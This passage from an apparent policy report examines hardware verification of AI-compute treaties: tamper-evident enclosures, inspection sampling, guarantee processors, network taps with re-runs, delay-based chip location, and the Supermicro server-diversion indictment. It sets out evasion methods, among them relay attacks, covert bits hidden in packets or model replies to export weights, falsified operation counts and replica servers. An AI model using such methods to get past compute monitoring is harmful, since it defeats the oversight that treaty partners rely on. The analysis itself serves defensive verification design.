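| Direct links between GPUs (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

This is a good reason to keep the memory inside. Dedicated encryption circuits could lower all three figures. The sensors need power even when the accelerator is unplugged, so the design again needs a battery unless it relies on an enclosure that generates its own key.

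Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would accept 1–2% in extra cost under ordinary conditions, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level political support.

### Why tamper-evidence can be enough

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification but not for enforcement, because cheating on verification works only if it stays hidden, while tampering can defeat enforcement even if it is detected.

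A state that wants to cheat on a treaty that relies on verification also wants its partners to believe it is complying, so it gains little from altering thousands of accelerators if an inspection will probably reveal the alterations. If it stops caring about discovery, it can leave the treaty openly, and verification has served its purpose because the other parties know. The enclosure therefore only has to reveal tampering, which requires no self-destruct mechanism and probably no battery.

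Enforcement means that the hardware itself prevents forbidden use, for example by not running without a current licence. The owner may decide to break the rule openly, with thousands of engineers and no interest in hiding the damage. Marks on the enclosure won't stop the accelerators from running, so the hardware has to disable itself before the owner can remove the restriction or extract the keys.

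An enclosure that generates its own key falls between these cases. When someone opens it, the key is lost and the accelerator can no longer sign reports, which is enough for verification. For enforcement, the accelerator would also have to depend on something that only that key can decrypt, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a state, because one employee of the manufacturer could unlock every device by leaking the firmware.

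Their distinction is convincing for rules on large-scale training, but the time between inspections has to be short compared with the time a violation takes. Evidence found at the next inspection is useful only if the treaty partners can still act on it. If a violator can finish a dangerous training run in two months and inspectors come every six months, tamper-evidence may only document the breach.

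### What exists for accelerators

Cankaya and colleagues cite 2026 work by Jonathan Happel on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators. The citation leads to the website of TamperSec, a company that develops such enclosures, not to a technical paper. In a recruitment notice on the forum LessWrong, Happel, posting as jonathan h, wrote that the product prevents modifications to AI chips at the scale of nanometres. The company was looking for engineers to design sensor layers and conductive traces, so the enclosure appears to be a mesh design. The notice gives no test results to support the company's claims, and no independent laboratory appears to have published an attack on a TamperSec enclosure or a measured rate of false alarms.

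*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting valuable models, calls for accelerators that keep a model safe even when someone physically attacks the hardware. It also calls for shielded racks, mainly to stop radio emissions from leaking secrets rather than to detect tampering.

Estimates of how long tamper-evidence will take to develop depend on what is counted as tamper-evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but includes seals and video surveillance in that category. It lists designing tamper-proof enclosures among the key difficulties of flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne think a small team could adapt existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators with two to ten person-years of work, and be ready to deploy them in one to three years.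 They want outside experts to attack the result before anyone relies on it. They expect that states can probably defeat even the best of the stronger enclosures now available, but nobody has been able to estimate the cost per device, which determines whether a state could alter thousands of accelerators.

### How many devices should inspectors examine?

Inspectors can't take apart 10,000 accelerators on every visit, so they have to work with samples. The calculation in Section 1 gives the chance of picking an altered chip, on the assumption that the inspector would recognise the tampering on sight. The seal tests show that this assumption is unsafe.

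Let *f* be the share of devices that someone has altered and *d* the probability that an inspection of an altered device reveals the alteration. A random inspection then succeeds with probability *fd*. Put into the sampling formula from section 1, this makes the chance that *n* inspections find at least one alteration about

1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*

For a 95% chance of at least one find, *n* has to be about 3 divided by *fd*. In a cluster of 10,000 devices, that gives:

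| Share altered | *d* = 1 (perfect inspection) | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (1,000 devices) | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% (100 devices) | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

If 1% of the devices are altered, perfect inspection therefore takes about 300 checks, and inspection that misses half the alterations takes about 600. In the section 1 example, with 1,000 altered chips, 50 inspections had a 99.5% chance of picking at least one altered chip. The chance of recognising one is 92% if *d* is one half and only about 40% if *d* is one tenth.

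When very few devices have been altered, inspection quality sets a hard limit on the chance of detection. If the operator has altered ten of 10,000 accelerators, and inspecting an altered one has a one-in-ten chance of revealing it (*d* = 0.1), then inspecting all 10,000 once has only a 65% chance of finding at least one.

The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose inspectors check 600 devices, of which 1% have been altered. If *d* is one half and the inspectors wrongly flag 1% of the untouched devices, they can expect three real finds and about six false ones. They have to examine the flagged devices again, more thoroughly, to tell the two apart before anyone accuses a government of cheating.

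The most important assumption is that the sample is random and the operator can't predict it. If the operator knows that inspectors always start with the racks nearest the door, it will alter chips at the back. The operator must also have no time to replace a chosen device before it is inspected. The operator may worry that the inspectors are choosing particular servers in order to spy on them. A coin-flip protocol, which Cankaya and colleagues use for a different part of their design, would prevent the operator from predicting the sample and the inspectors from choosing it. Each side picks a secret number and gives the other its hash, then both reveal their numbers, and the combination determines which devices to inspect.

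The sample must also come from a complete list. Petrie and Aarne warn that a company might report a few altered devices as lost or unavailable. An inspector who picks replacements will never see the altered devices, so a missing device should count as a failed inspection until the operator can account for it.

The least obvious assumption is that each inspection has an independent chance of success. That is reasonable if *d* is one half because tired inspectors overlook half the marks, but not if it is one half because there is an even chance that the attackers have found a method that leaves no visible mark. If they have, every altered device will pass, and 6,000 inspections are no better than 600. Only a different kind of inspection would help, such as weighing every sampled tray, X-raying some of them, and taking a few completely apart.

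## Can hardware show what a cluster was used for?

An operator could pass every check described so far and still be training a forbidden model. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), so a single accelerator looks much the same in either case. They differ in which data goes in, which chips receive the results and how long the chain of calculations continues.

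An operator can hide training behind genuine inference work, as in section 1. Petrie and Aarne describe how a developer could also stay under a limit on training by declaring the stages of a single run as several unrelated runs. To detect either deception, a verifier needs evidence of how data moved between chips and between runs.

Two designs would provide evidence of what a cluster was used for. One puts a trusted processor beside the accelerator. The other records traffic at the edge of the cluster and lets a verifier test samples of it later.

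### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor is the auxiliary chip that shares the flexHEG enclosure with the accelerator (see section 5). It collects data about the accelerator's work, checks the data against agreed rules and signs a certificate with the result. The certificate can state only that the work complied, so the model and its training data never leave the device.

The processor could draw on the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, built-in performance counters or power use. An existing flexHEG prototype measures power at high resolution. Power readings are hard to fake without physical changes, and they can suggest what type of work is running, but they don't identify the model or the data.

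To enforce rules, the guarantee processor must also be able to stop the accelerator, for example when the licence mentioned in section 5 expires. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence specify the oldest acceptable version of the rules. If licences last three months, an operator can ignore a new rule for up to three months.

Whoever controls the rules could cripple another country's clusters, so the guarantee processor would accept a rule update only if enough parties signed it, for example three of five governments.

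### The interlock

A guarantee processor beside the accelerator depends on data that reaches it through other components. For instance, a plug-in card could read the accelerator's memory through the server, but a skilled operator might alter the data on the way.

Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator. The guarantee processor can read everything that passes. It needs little information about the accelerator's internal design, so the same interlock could work with chips from several manufacturers.

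The interlock also controls which chips can work together. The operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates a random key for its outgoing data and sends the encrypted key only to the approved recipients. Other accelerators can't decrypt the data. This makes a rule such as "no more than 1,000 accelerators may train one model" enforceable.

Each sender uses one key for all its recipients to save computation, so someone who breaks into one recipient can read that sender's traffic and forge the sender's messages.

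The easiest place to add an interlock to existing equipment is the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. These cards already contain processors and encryption circuits, and Amazon fits its own cards to NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. But the GPUs inside such a rack exchange data over separate NVLink connections, which bypass the network card, so an interlock on the card would cover only traffic between racks. It could read the GPUs' memory to fill the gap, but the operator might falsify the readings. Complete coverage requires an interlock much closer to the GPUs, which can't be added without the manufacturer's help.

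### Declaring the calculation

Traffic shows where data went but not what each accelerator did with it. Petrie and Aarne's preferred solution is for the operator's software to declare every operation, such as "multiply these two matrices" or "send this block to accelerator 12". The declarations form a compute graph, a record of all the steps that led to each piece of data.

An operator can declare the whole computation graph in advance if the steps are fixed. In many modern models, the path each piece of data takes is determined during the run, so the software has to declare the operations as it goes.

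The guarantee processor checks the declarations by repeating a random part of the work, which can take very little computation. Each entry in the product of two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices depends on one row and one column, so checking one entry takes a hundred-millionth of the full calculation. Checking almost any entry will expose an accelerator that did something else entirely, but detecting a few falsified entries takes many more checks. Petrie and Aarne suggest a processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU, or about 0.5% of the GPU's capacity.

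Software then searches the graph for forbidden work. It might look for gradient descent, the repeated adjustment of a model's weights that characterises training.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would add about 10 kilobytes per second to the graph, so 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte per second, or 86 terabytes a day. No single guarantee processor could hold all of that, so the processors would each have to analyse part of it and then combine their summaries. Timing the checks is also difficult, because an operator might change the data between a declaration and its check. Petrie and Aarne expect the description language and checking system alone to take about 20 person-years.

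### Counting operations across chips

Some rules can be checked with much less than the full graph. Several AI regulations use the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of training, as a rough measure of a model's capability. Checking a limit on FLOPs requires only a reliable total for each model, but many chips contribute to that total and pass data back and forth.

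Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B. B performs another 1,000 and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000 and counts its own work twice.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a separate count for every accelerator that contributed to its data. The interlock sends the whole list with each transfer. For each accelerator, the receiving interlock keeps the higher of its own count and the one it received.

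| Step | List at A | List at B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B returns its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

A's list now adds up to the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange in training but would be a burden on short, frequent messages.

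The operator could try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as new data. To prevent this, the interlock records a hash of all data from outside. An auditor must then confirm either that the data is what the operator claims or that it is old enough to make the trick impractical. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a run stops at 10^26 operations and outside data must be three months old. Reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.)

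The method assumes that each interlock correctly counts its own accelerator's work, whether from performance counters, instructions or power use. If the operator falsifies that first count, every other interlock will add up the wrong number. The lorry drivers in section 2 exploited the same weakness when they used magnets to falsify their tachograph readings.

### Recording traffic without a shared trusted chip

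Rival states would both have to trust the guarantee processor. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks mutual trust in the processor is the wrong goal. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Such changes are almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

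In his design, each side trusts only its own computers. The parts that both sides must trust are simple optical components that inspectors can examine under a microscope, such as a splitter made by fusing glass fibres.

The verifier installs a network tap, a device that copies traffic, on the link between a group of accelerators and the outside world. For inference, a group might contain a few hundred accelerators. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

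The prover will worry that the verifier's tap leaks secrets along with the hashes it is meant to send. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, and the prover calculates the same hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap could still hide information in the timing or colour of its light pulses, so the prover's equipment receives each signal and sends a new one carrying the same data. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the prover did not change the hashes.

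### One challenge, step by step

Suppose a customer uses a chatbot on 3 March, and the verifier decides to check the reply in June.

1. On 3 March the customer's prompt enters the cluster and the reply leaves over the same link, mixed with other traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It has no information about where one reply ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes travel to both sides, and each side stores them and records when they arrived.
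4. The prover keeps the original traffic and an index of which hashes belong to which work.
5. In June the verifier picks one of the March hashes at random and sends its choice into a secure room over a one-way link.
6. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the model and the technical settings needed to repeat the calculation.
7. The room contains three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster hashes the traffic and compares the result with the March hash.
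8. Each cluster runs the model again, compares the new reply with the recorded one and checks whether the work complied with the rules.
9. If the three clusters agree, a short verdict goes to both sides.

One hash may cover several replies. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). If two replies have 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second, so the prover must supply both prompts.

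If a forbidden model produced the March reply and the prover replaces the record in May, the new record won't match the hash the verifier has had since March. Deleting the record doesn't help, because a missing record counts as a failed challenge.

The prover might instead keep the true record and claim that an approved model generated the reply. The hash will match, but the approved model will almost certainly produce a different reply when the clusters run it.

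This last check needs care because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the result. Cankaya argues that the clusters can reproduce a reply exactly if the prover records the type of hardware, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed at once. He has demonstrated software that does this for a small model.

The verifier could also re-run the work on an accelerator it does not trust. A small trusted computer would send the accelerator the inputs but withhold the recorded reply, so that a sabotaged accelerator could not copy it.

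### What the fingerprinting paper tested

Cankaya also led the 2026 paper on fingerprinting a cluster's input and output, which describes the tap in much more detail. It proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that both hashes traffic and removes hidden messages from it.

Network packets contain details that a computer can choose freely, such as a port number. A sender who chooses port 5000 for "no" and 5001 for "yes" transmits one hidden bit per connection. At 1,000 connections per second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces such details with random values that neither side controls and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information.

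Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the gateway, in Python, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. By their high estimate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could send out 40 gigabytes per second, about 8,000 times as much. They expect specialised hardware to close the gap, and there is good reason to think it could. Other researchers have cleaned traffic in a similar way at 100 gigabits per second, and commercial programmable chips can hash at the required speed. But nobody has shown that the parts work together, or tested the whole gateway against a determined attacker.

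The other results are calculations. In the worst case, the prover would have to store 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The hashes also need protection against guessing. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a verifier with one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together prevents such guessing.

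In the most worrying calculation, a dishonest prover hides messages in the model's own replies. If the re-run tolerates small differences, the prover can use them to hide about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact re-runs would largely close this channel, so they are essential to the design.

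The paper leaves several large problems to others:

- finding undeclared clusters
- building the secure room and deciding whether declared work is lawful
- preventing radio, power-line or other hidden links out of the building
- limiting secret messages that enter the cluster inside ordinary prompts

The gateway also doesn't directly prevent secret work inside the cluster, though it makes the results hard to export. That is a serious obstacle if the result is a large model, but a much smaller one if the operator only wants the answer to a single question.

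### The two designs among six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle reveal violations without the others:

1. security features inside AI chips
2. network taps and analysis of the traffic
3. sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with partial re-runs of declared work
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
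6. national intelligence

They place flexHEG in the second layer, though a guarantee processor built into the accelerator would be closer to the first. Cankaya's low-trust design uses taps from the second layer and re-runs from the third.

The sensors in the third layer matter because random checks can only test records that exist. If an operator trains a secret model and exports nothing, no record of that work reaches the verifier. Power measurements could reveal that the accelerators did more work than the operator declared. Cankaya also wants to compare declared work with the cluster's capacity, but the method is still under development.

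Another option is a memory challenge, in which the verifier fills the accelerators' memory with random data and asks for parts of it back. A correct and fast answer shows that the data was taking up the memory, leaving no room for a hidden model at that moment. Filling the main memory of a group of accelerators would take tens of minutes, and filling the group's disks would take hours, so the verifier couldn't run the challenge constantly.

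A treaty that used both designs would not have two fully independent layers, because both rely heavily on network traffic and a hidden radio link could carry data past either one. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would add a more independent check. Baker and colleagues also consider these sources closer to ready, and expect the technical layers to remain possible to evade until research makes substantial progress.

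### How the designs compare

| | Guarantee processor | Taps and re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Readiness** | Prototype that measures power; no complete system | Software simulation of the gateway; no complete system |
| **Confidentiality** | Sensitive data stays inside the enclosure | Verifier's computers process samples in a sealed room |
| **Retrofit** | Partial, through the network card | Good for inference; harder for training |
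| **Extra computation** | Continuous checks and encryption | Re-runs of a small sample |
| **Physical security** | Enclosures around accelerators | Guards, shielding and inspected cables around the cluster; stricter protection for the room |
| **Can it block forbidden work?** | Yes | No |

Petrie and Aarne think a $10–100 million project could deploy flexHEG in two to four years if it is easy to fit to existing equipment. If flexHEG has to be built into new accelerators, they expect those accelerators to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI work. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months of an agreement. He uses existing components, which makes that more plausible, but the secure room and shielding still need a lot of development.

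The low-trust design needs little extra computation. If each of the 3,200 random checks in the section 1 example covers a 1,000-token reply, the checks cover 3.2 million tokens, which a cluster of 100,000 GPUs can produce in 0.016 seconds. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed warned that imitating an AI chip in software could take 10,000 times as much computation as using the chip. Even then, the re-runs would take about as much computation as the cluster does in 160 seconds. This leaves out processing the prompts, but the total should still be small.

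Training is harder to check because the accelerators exchange so much data that the verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one group or tap much faster internal links. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether optical splitters work at those speeds.

### Objections and replies

Cankaya's main objection to the guarantee processor is that one hidden flaw could defeat it everywhere. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design, scanning random chips and using several processors from different manufacturers that must agree. These measures would help, but they would not rule out the chemical sabotage Cankaya describes. If two processors can outvote a third, the manufacturers of those two could still collude. Under a treaty between rivals, each government would want its own processor in every enclosure and would have to accept its rival's beside it.

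Supporters of flexHEG can answer that Cankaya's design moves the trust problem into the secure room. The verifier's computers handle the prover's model weights and customer data there, and Cankaya accepts that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A dishonest verifier could also deliberately make its cluster disagree, which prevents a verdict and reveals one bit. He replies that the room may need only three racks, so the prover can guard it far more strictly than a whole data centre, and that the two sides can agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

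Cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the room. They let the prover show that a calculation is correct without revealing the model's weights. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a calculation on 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 3,200 proofs would take about 30 days on one GPU. That is feasible for a model of that size, but frontier models are much larger, and current proofs don't reproduce an accelerator's exact rounding.

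Baker and colleagues object more broadly that any device outside the chip has to infer the chip's work from incomplete evidence. They think such devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work. Cankaya largely accepts this, because he thinks many checks, each with a modest chance of detection, may deter a state that wants to stay hidden. As with the altered chips in section 1, sampling works better against a long training run than against a brief forbidden use, which may leave only one record to find.

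Detection is also a weaker deterrent if the prover can plausibly blame a fault. A failed re-run might be caused by cheating, a software error or a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya wants the parties to measure normal error rates beforehand and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but he hasn't yet specified them. The guarantee processor has the same problem, and a false alarm there could also stop a legitimate training run.

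Both designs still need physical protection. A guarantee processor is useful only while its enclosure keeps the operator away from the interlock, and taps only if every cable passes through them and no hidden transmitter bypasses them. Cankaya thinks limiting hidden links to less than a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them, and proposes doing so with radio jamming and filters on power lines. At one kilobit per second, exporting a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but sending out a short answer would take seconds.

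## Do location checks and inspections keep exported chips in approved places?

The most detailed public account of how inspections of exported AI hardware can fail comes from a criminal case that has not yet gone to trial. On 19 March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around NVIDIA's accelerators. They charged the men, but not the company, with conspiring to divert servers to China without the licences US law requires. Supermicro (2026) identified the men as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a senior vice president who sat on its board; Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor; and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed sales in Taiwan.

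### What prosecutors allege

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company that the indictment calls Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

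To hide the missing servers, the defendants allegedly placed thousands of "dummies", or non-working replicas, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Some stood in a rented warehouse during an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Prosecutors say some of the same replicas were used again for a US Department of Commerce inspection, which Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* dates to December. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker allegedly using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes.

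The indictment, as Nonproarchive reads it, also alleges that Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments as Company-1's orders grew, and that Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) describes an episode from the indictment in which Sun took photos and videos of the replicas for an auditor who was off-site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

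Each alleged deception was aimed at a different check:

| Check | Alleged deception | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| End-user documents | False records named Company-1 as the end user | The seller relied on papers from the buyer and its own salespeople |
| Proof that the buyer had room for the servers | False data-centre leases | A lease on paper doesn't show that the space exists |
| Holds on suspicious orders | Liaw and Chang worked to lift them | Senior sales staff had influence over compliance decisions |
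| Warehouse count | Thousands of replicas | An auditor who counts casings learns nothing about the chips inside |
| Serial numbers | Stickers moved with a hair dryer | The number was on a label that anyone could move |
| Auditor's visit | A "friendly" auditor, and pictures in place of a visit | The result depended on one person's honesty |

The Department of Justice says only that replicas were staged in an attempt to pass the Commerce inspection, so the case does not prove that they fooled a federal officer.

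Sun's case has advanced furthest. On 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His sentencing is scheduled for September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) links the delay to a grand jury subpoena that Supermicro received. An investigation led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, though Supermicro dismissed some employees for breaking its policies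 or code of conduct. Sun's plea doesn't settle the charges against Chang and Liaw, who are presumed innocent.

### Would a live challenge have exposed the replicas?

An honest inspector using a cryptographic check would almost certainly have detected the replica servers. The inspector could have picked a few servers at random, had them plugged in, and sent each GPU a fresh challenge from the inspector's own computer. A replica has no working accelerator, so it has no key to sign a reply. If 90% of the servers in a warehouse were replicas, a random sample of three would include no replicas only once in a thousand visits. Even just switching on the three servers would have revealed any replicas among them.

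A signed reply from the GPU would also have exposed the moved stickers, because the GPU's identity is in its device certificate and moving a sticker to another machine doesn't transfer it. The manufacturer would need a record of which GPUs it built into each server, but it can make that record on the assembly line.

The indictment names three NVIDIA models, the H100 and H200 from the Hopper generation and the B200 from the Blackwell generation. NVIDIA's remote attestation service already supported both generations before the August 2025 audit.

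A careful smuggler would have adapted. They could keep a few genuine servers near the door, which works only if the inspector doesn't choose at random. They could also use the relay attack from section 4, hiding a small computer in the replica to pass the challenge to the genuine server in China. But the inspector can time the response, which would be delayed by the trip to China and back.

With attestation, it also matters less if no auditor is present, because the signed replies can go directly to the manufacturer's compliance office or to the government. Photographs of the servers couldn't replace the signed replies. But someone trustworthy still has to choose which servers to check and control the connection.

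### Locating a chip by delay

The same timing can locate a chip without a visit. A verifier runs a server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and measures the time until the reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

*d* ≤ *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The division by two is there because the signal goes out and comes back. A reply in 10 milliseconds means that light could have covered 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

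In practice the chip will be nearer than that, because light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours and routers add delay. A verifier who distrusts the operator should still assume signals travel at the full speed of light, because the operator could make a distant chip look nearer by installing a radio link, which carries signals at close to that speed.

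Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be across the border in Malaysia. The southern tip of Hainan, a large Chinese island, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 13 milliseconds to reply. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. The chip could still be outside Malaysia, because Bangkok and Ho Chi Minh City are also close enough to reply in that time. Each server's reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, so with servers in several cities the verifier can narrow the location to the area where the circles overlap.

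Location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within about a millisecond to show that it isn't in China. This method can place a chip in a region, and sometimes in a country, but it can't distinguish an approved data hall from a neighbouring warehouse.

An operator can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its replies, but can never make it seem nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply could mean that the chip is in Shanghai, or that it is in the right building behind a congested network. A verifier who treats every slow reply as proof of smuggling will accuse many honest operators, so slow replies should lead to more measurements and then, if they persist, to a visit.

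Each millisecond the chip spends preparing a signature also adds 150 kilometres to the radius. If signing takes 50 milliseconds, the radius grows by 7,500 kilometres and the Singapore measurement no longer excludes China. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but an operator who sped up signing could then make the chip appear closer than it is.

Cryptographers solved this problem in principle in 1993, when Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a protocol that keeps the slow calculations out of the timed part. The chip first commits to a secret string of random bits. The verifier then sends its own random bits one at a time, and the chip combines each with the next secret bit and replies immediately, which takes almost no computation. Afterwards the chip reveals its secret string and signs a record of the exchange. A relay near the verifier can't wait for the distant chip's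 reply, so it has to guess each one, with an even chance of being right. The chance of guessing 40 replies in a row correctly is about one in a trillion. Ordinary attestation has no such timed exchange, so the chip or its firmware would have to support one.

These location checks assume that the key is still in the chip. Anyone who extracts the key can put it in a cheap device near the verifier's server, and that device will respond promptly while the accelerator runs in China. A smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip, so this is a poor way to smuggle thousands of accelerators unless a flaw lets software extract the keys in bulk.

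A much simpler option for smugglers is to leave the chip disconnected. A chip that never replies can't be located, and a server in storage can't reply either. A location rule therefore needs a deadline for the first reply after delivery and an investigation when replies stop. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted in about three weeks, and the audit they describe came about three months later. Daily checks would have made the missing replies noticeable within days of installation or of a missed deadline, though the servers might already have been in China by then.

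### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's monitoring service Fleet Intelligence, described in section 4, already does some of this. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send data about power, temperature, faults and configuration to NVIDIA's cloud. The agent can read the server's settings but can't change them, and its source code is public, so customers can check what it collects. Operators see their GPUs on a dashboard, grouped by location.

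The location function in NVIDIA's software uses network delay to estimate which country a chip is in. It doesn't use GPS, which would work badly inside a data centre, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that participation was voluntary when NVIDIA presented the software in December 2025.

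That changed on 30 November 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service was monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, and that NVIDIA will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool will verify which chips the companies have, and where, for Commerce Department audits.

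Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips (section 1), about 200 times as many as the service covered. The requirement will raise coverage, but it applies only to neoclouds, and a smuggler's shell company may not identify itself as one.

A bigger weakness is that the operator controls the installation. If a neocloud buys 1,000 servers, enrols 600 and sends the other 400 to China, the dashboard will correctly show 600 healthy servers. Someone would have to compare that number with the sales records to notice the missing 400, and those records may be incomplete because servers pass through builders and resellers.

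NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, suggest how large such gaps might be. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling, and the company says it complies with export law. NVIDIA says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Yet Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors that November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The records don't show whether any of those chips later went to China. Bloomberg also reported that the Megaspeed sales NVIDIA disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short. A manufacturer that can't account for a customer's purchases can't tell whether the customer has enrolled all its chips.

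The service also lacks attestation for Hopper GPUs, an older generation that includes the H100 and H200, so it depends on what software on the operator's machine reports about them. An operator who altered that software might make it report GPUs as present when they are elsewhere. Two of the three models in the Supermicro indictment are Hopper GPUs.

The timing test's bound of *ct*/2 applies to whichever device sends the timed reply. For Blackwell and later chips, the test therefore locates the GPU if the reply requires the GPU's key. If the agent replies and the GPU signs a separate report, an operator could run the agent in Malaysia and forward the GPU's report from China. A government that wants to rely on the service should have outside experts test whether the timed reply requires the GPU's key.

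A failed check doesn't stop a GPU from working. After the Supermicro indictment, NVIDIA said that it provides no service or support for diverted systems (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). This makes smuggled servers less attractive, but buyers who allegedly paid for hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of them evidently thought they could manage without that support.

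Location checks are most useful for narrowing down where to inspect. An honest operator can easily give officials a current inventory, and inspectors can concentrate on companies whose chips are missing, don't respond or have uncertain locations.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Representatives Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House. Foster said the bill passed out of committee unanimously, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*.

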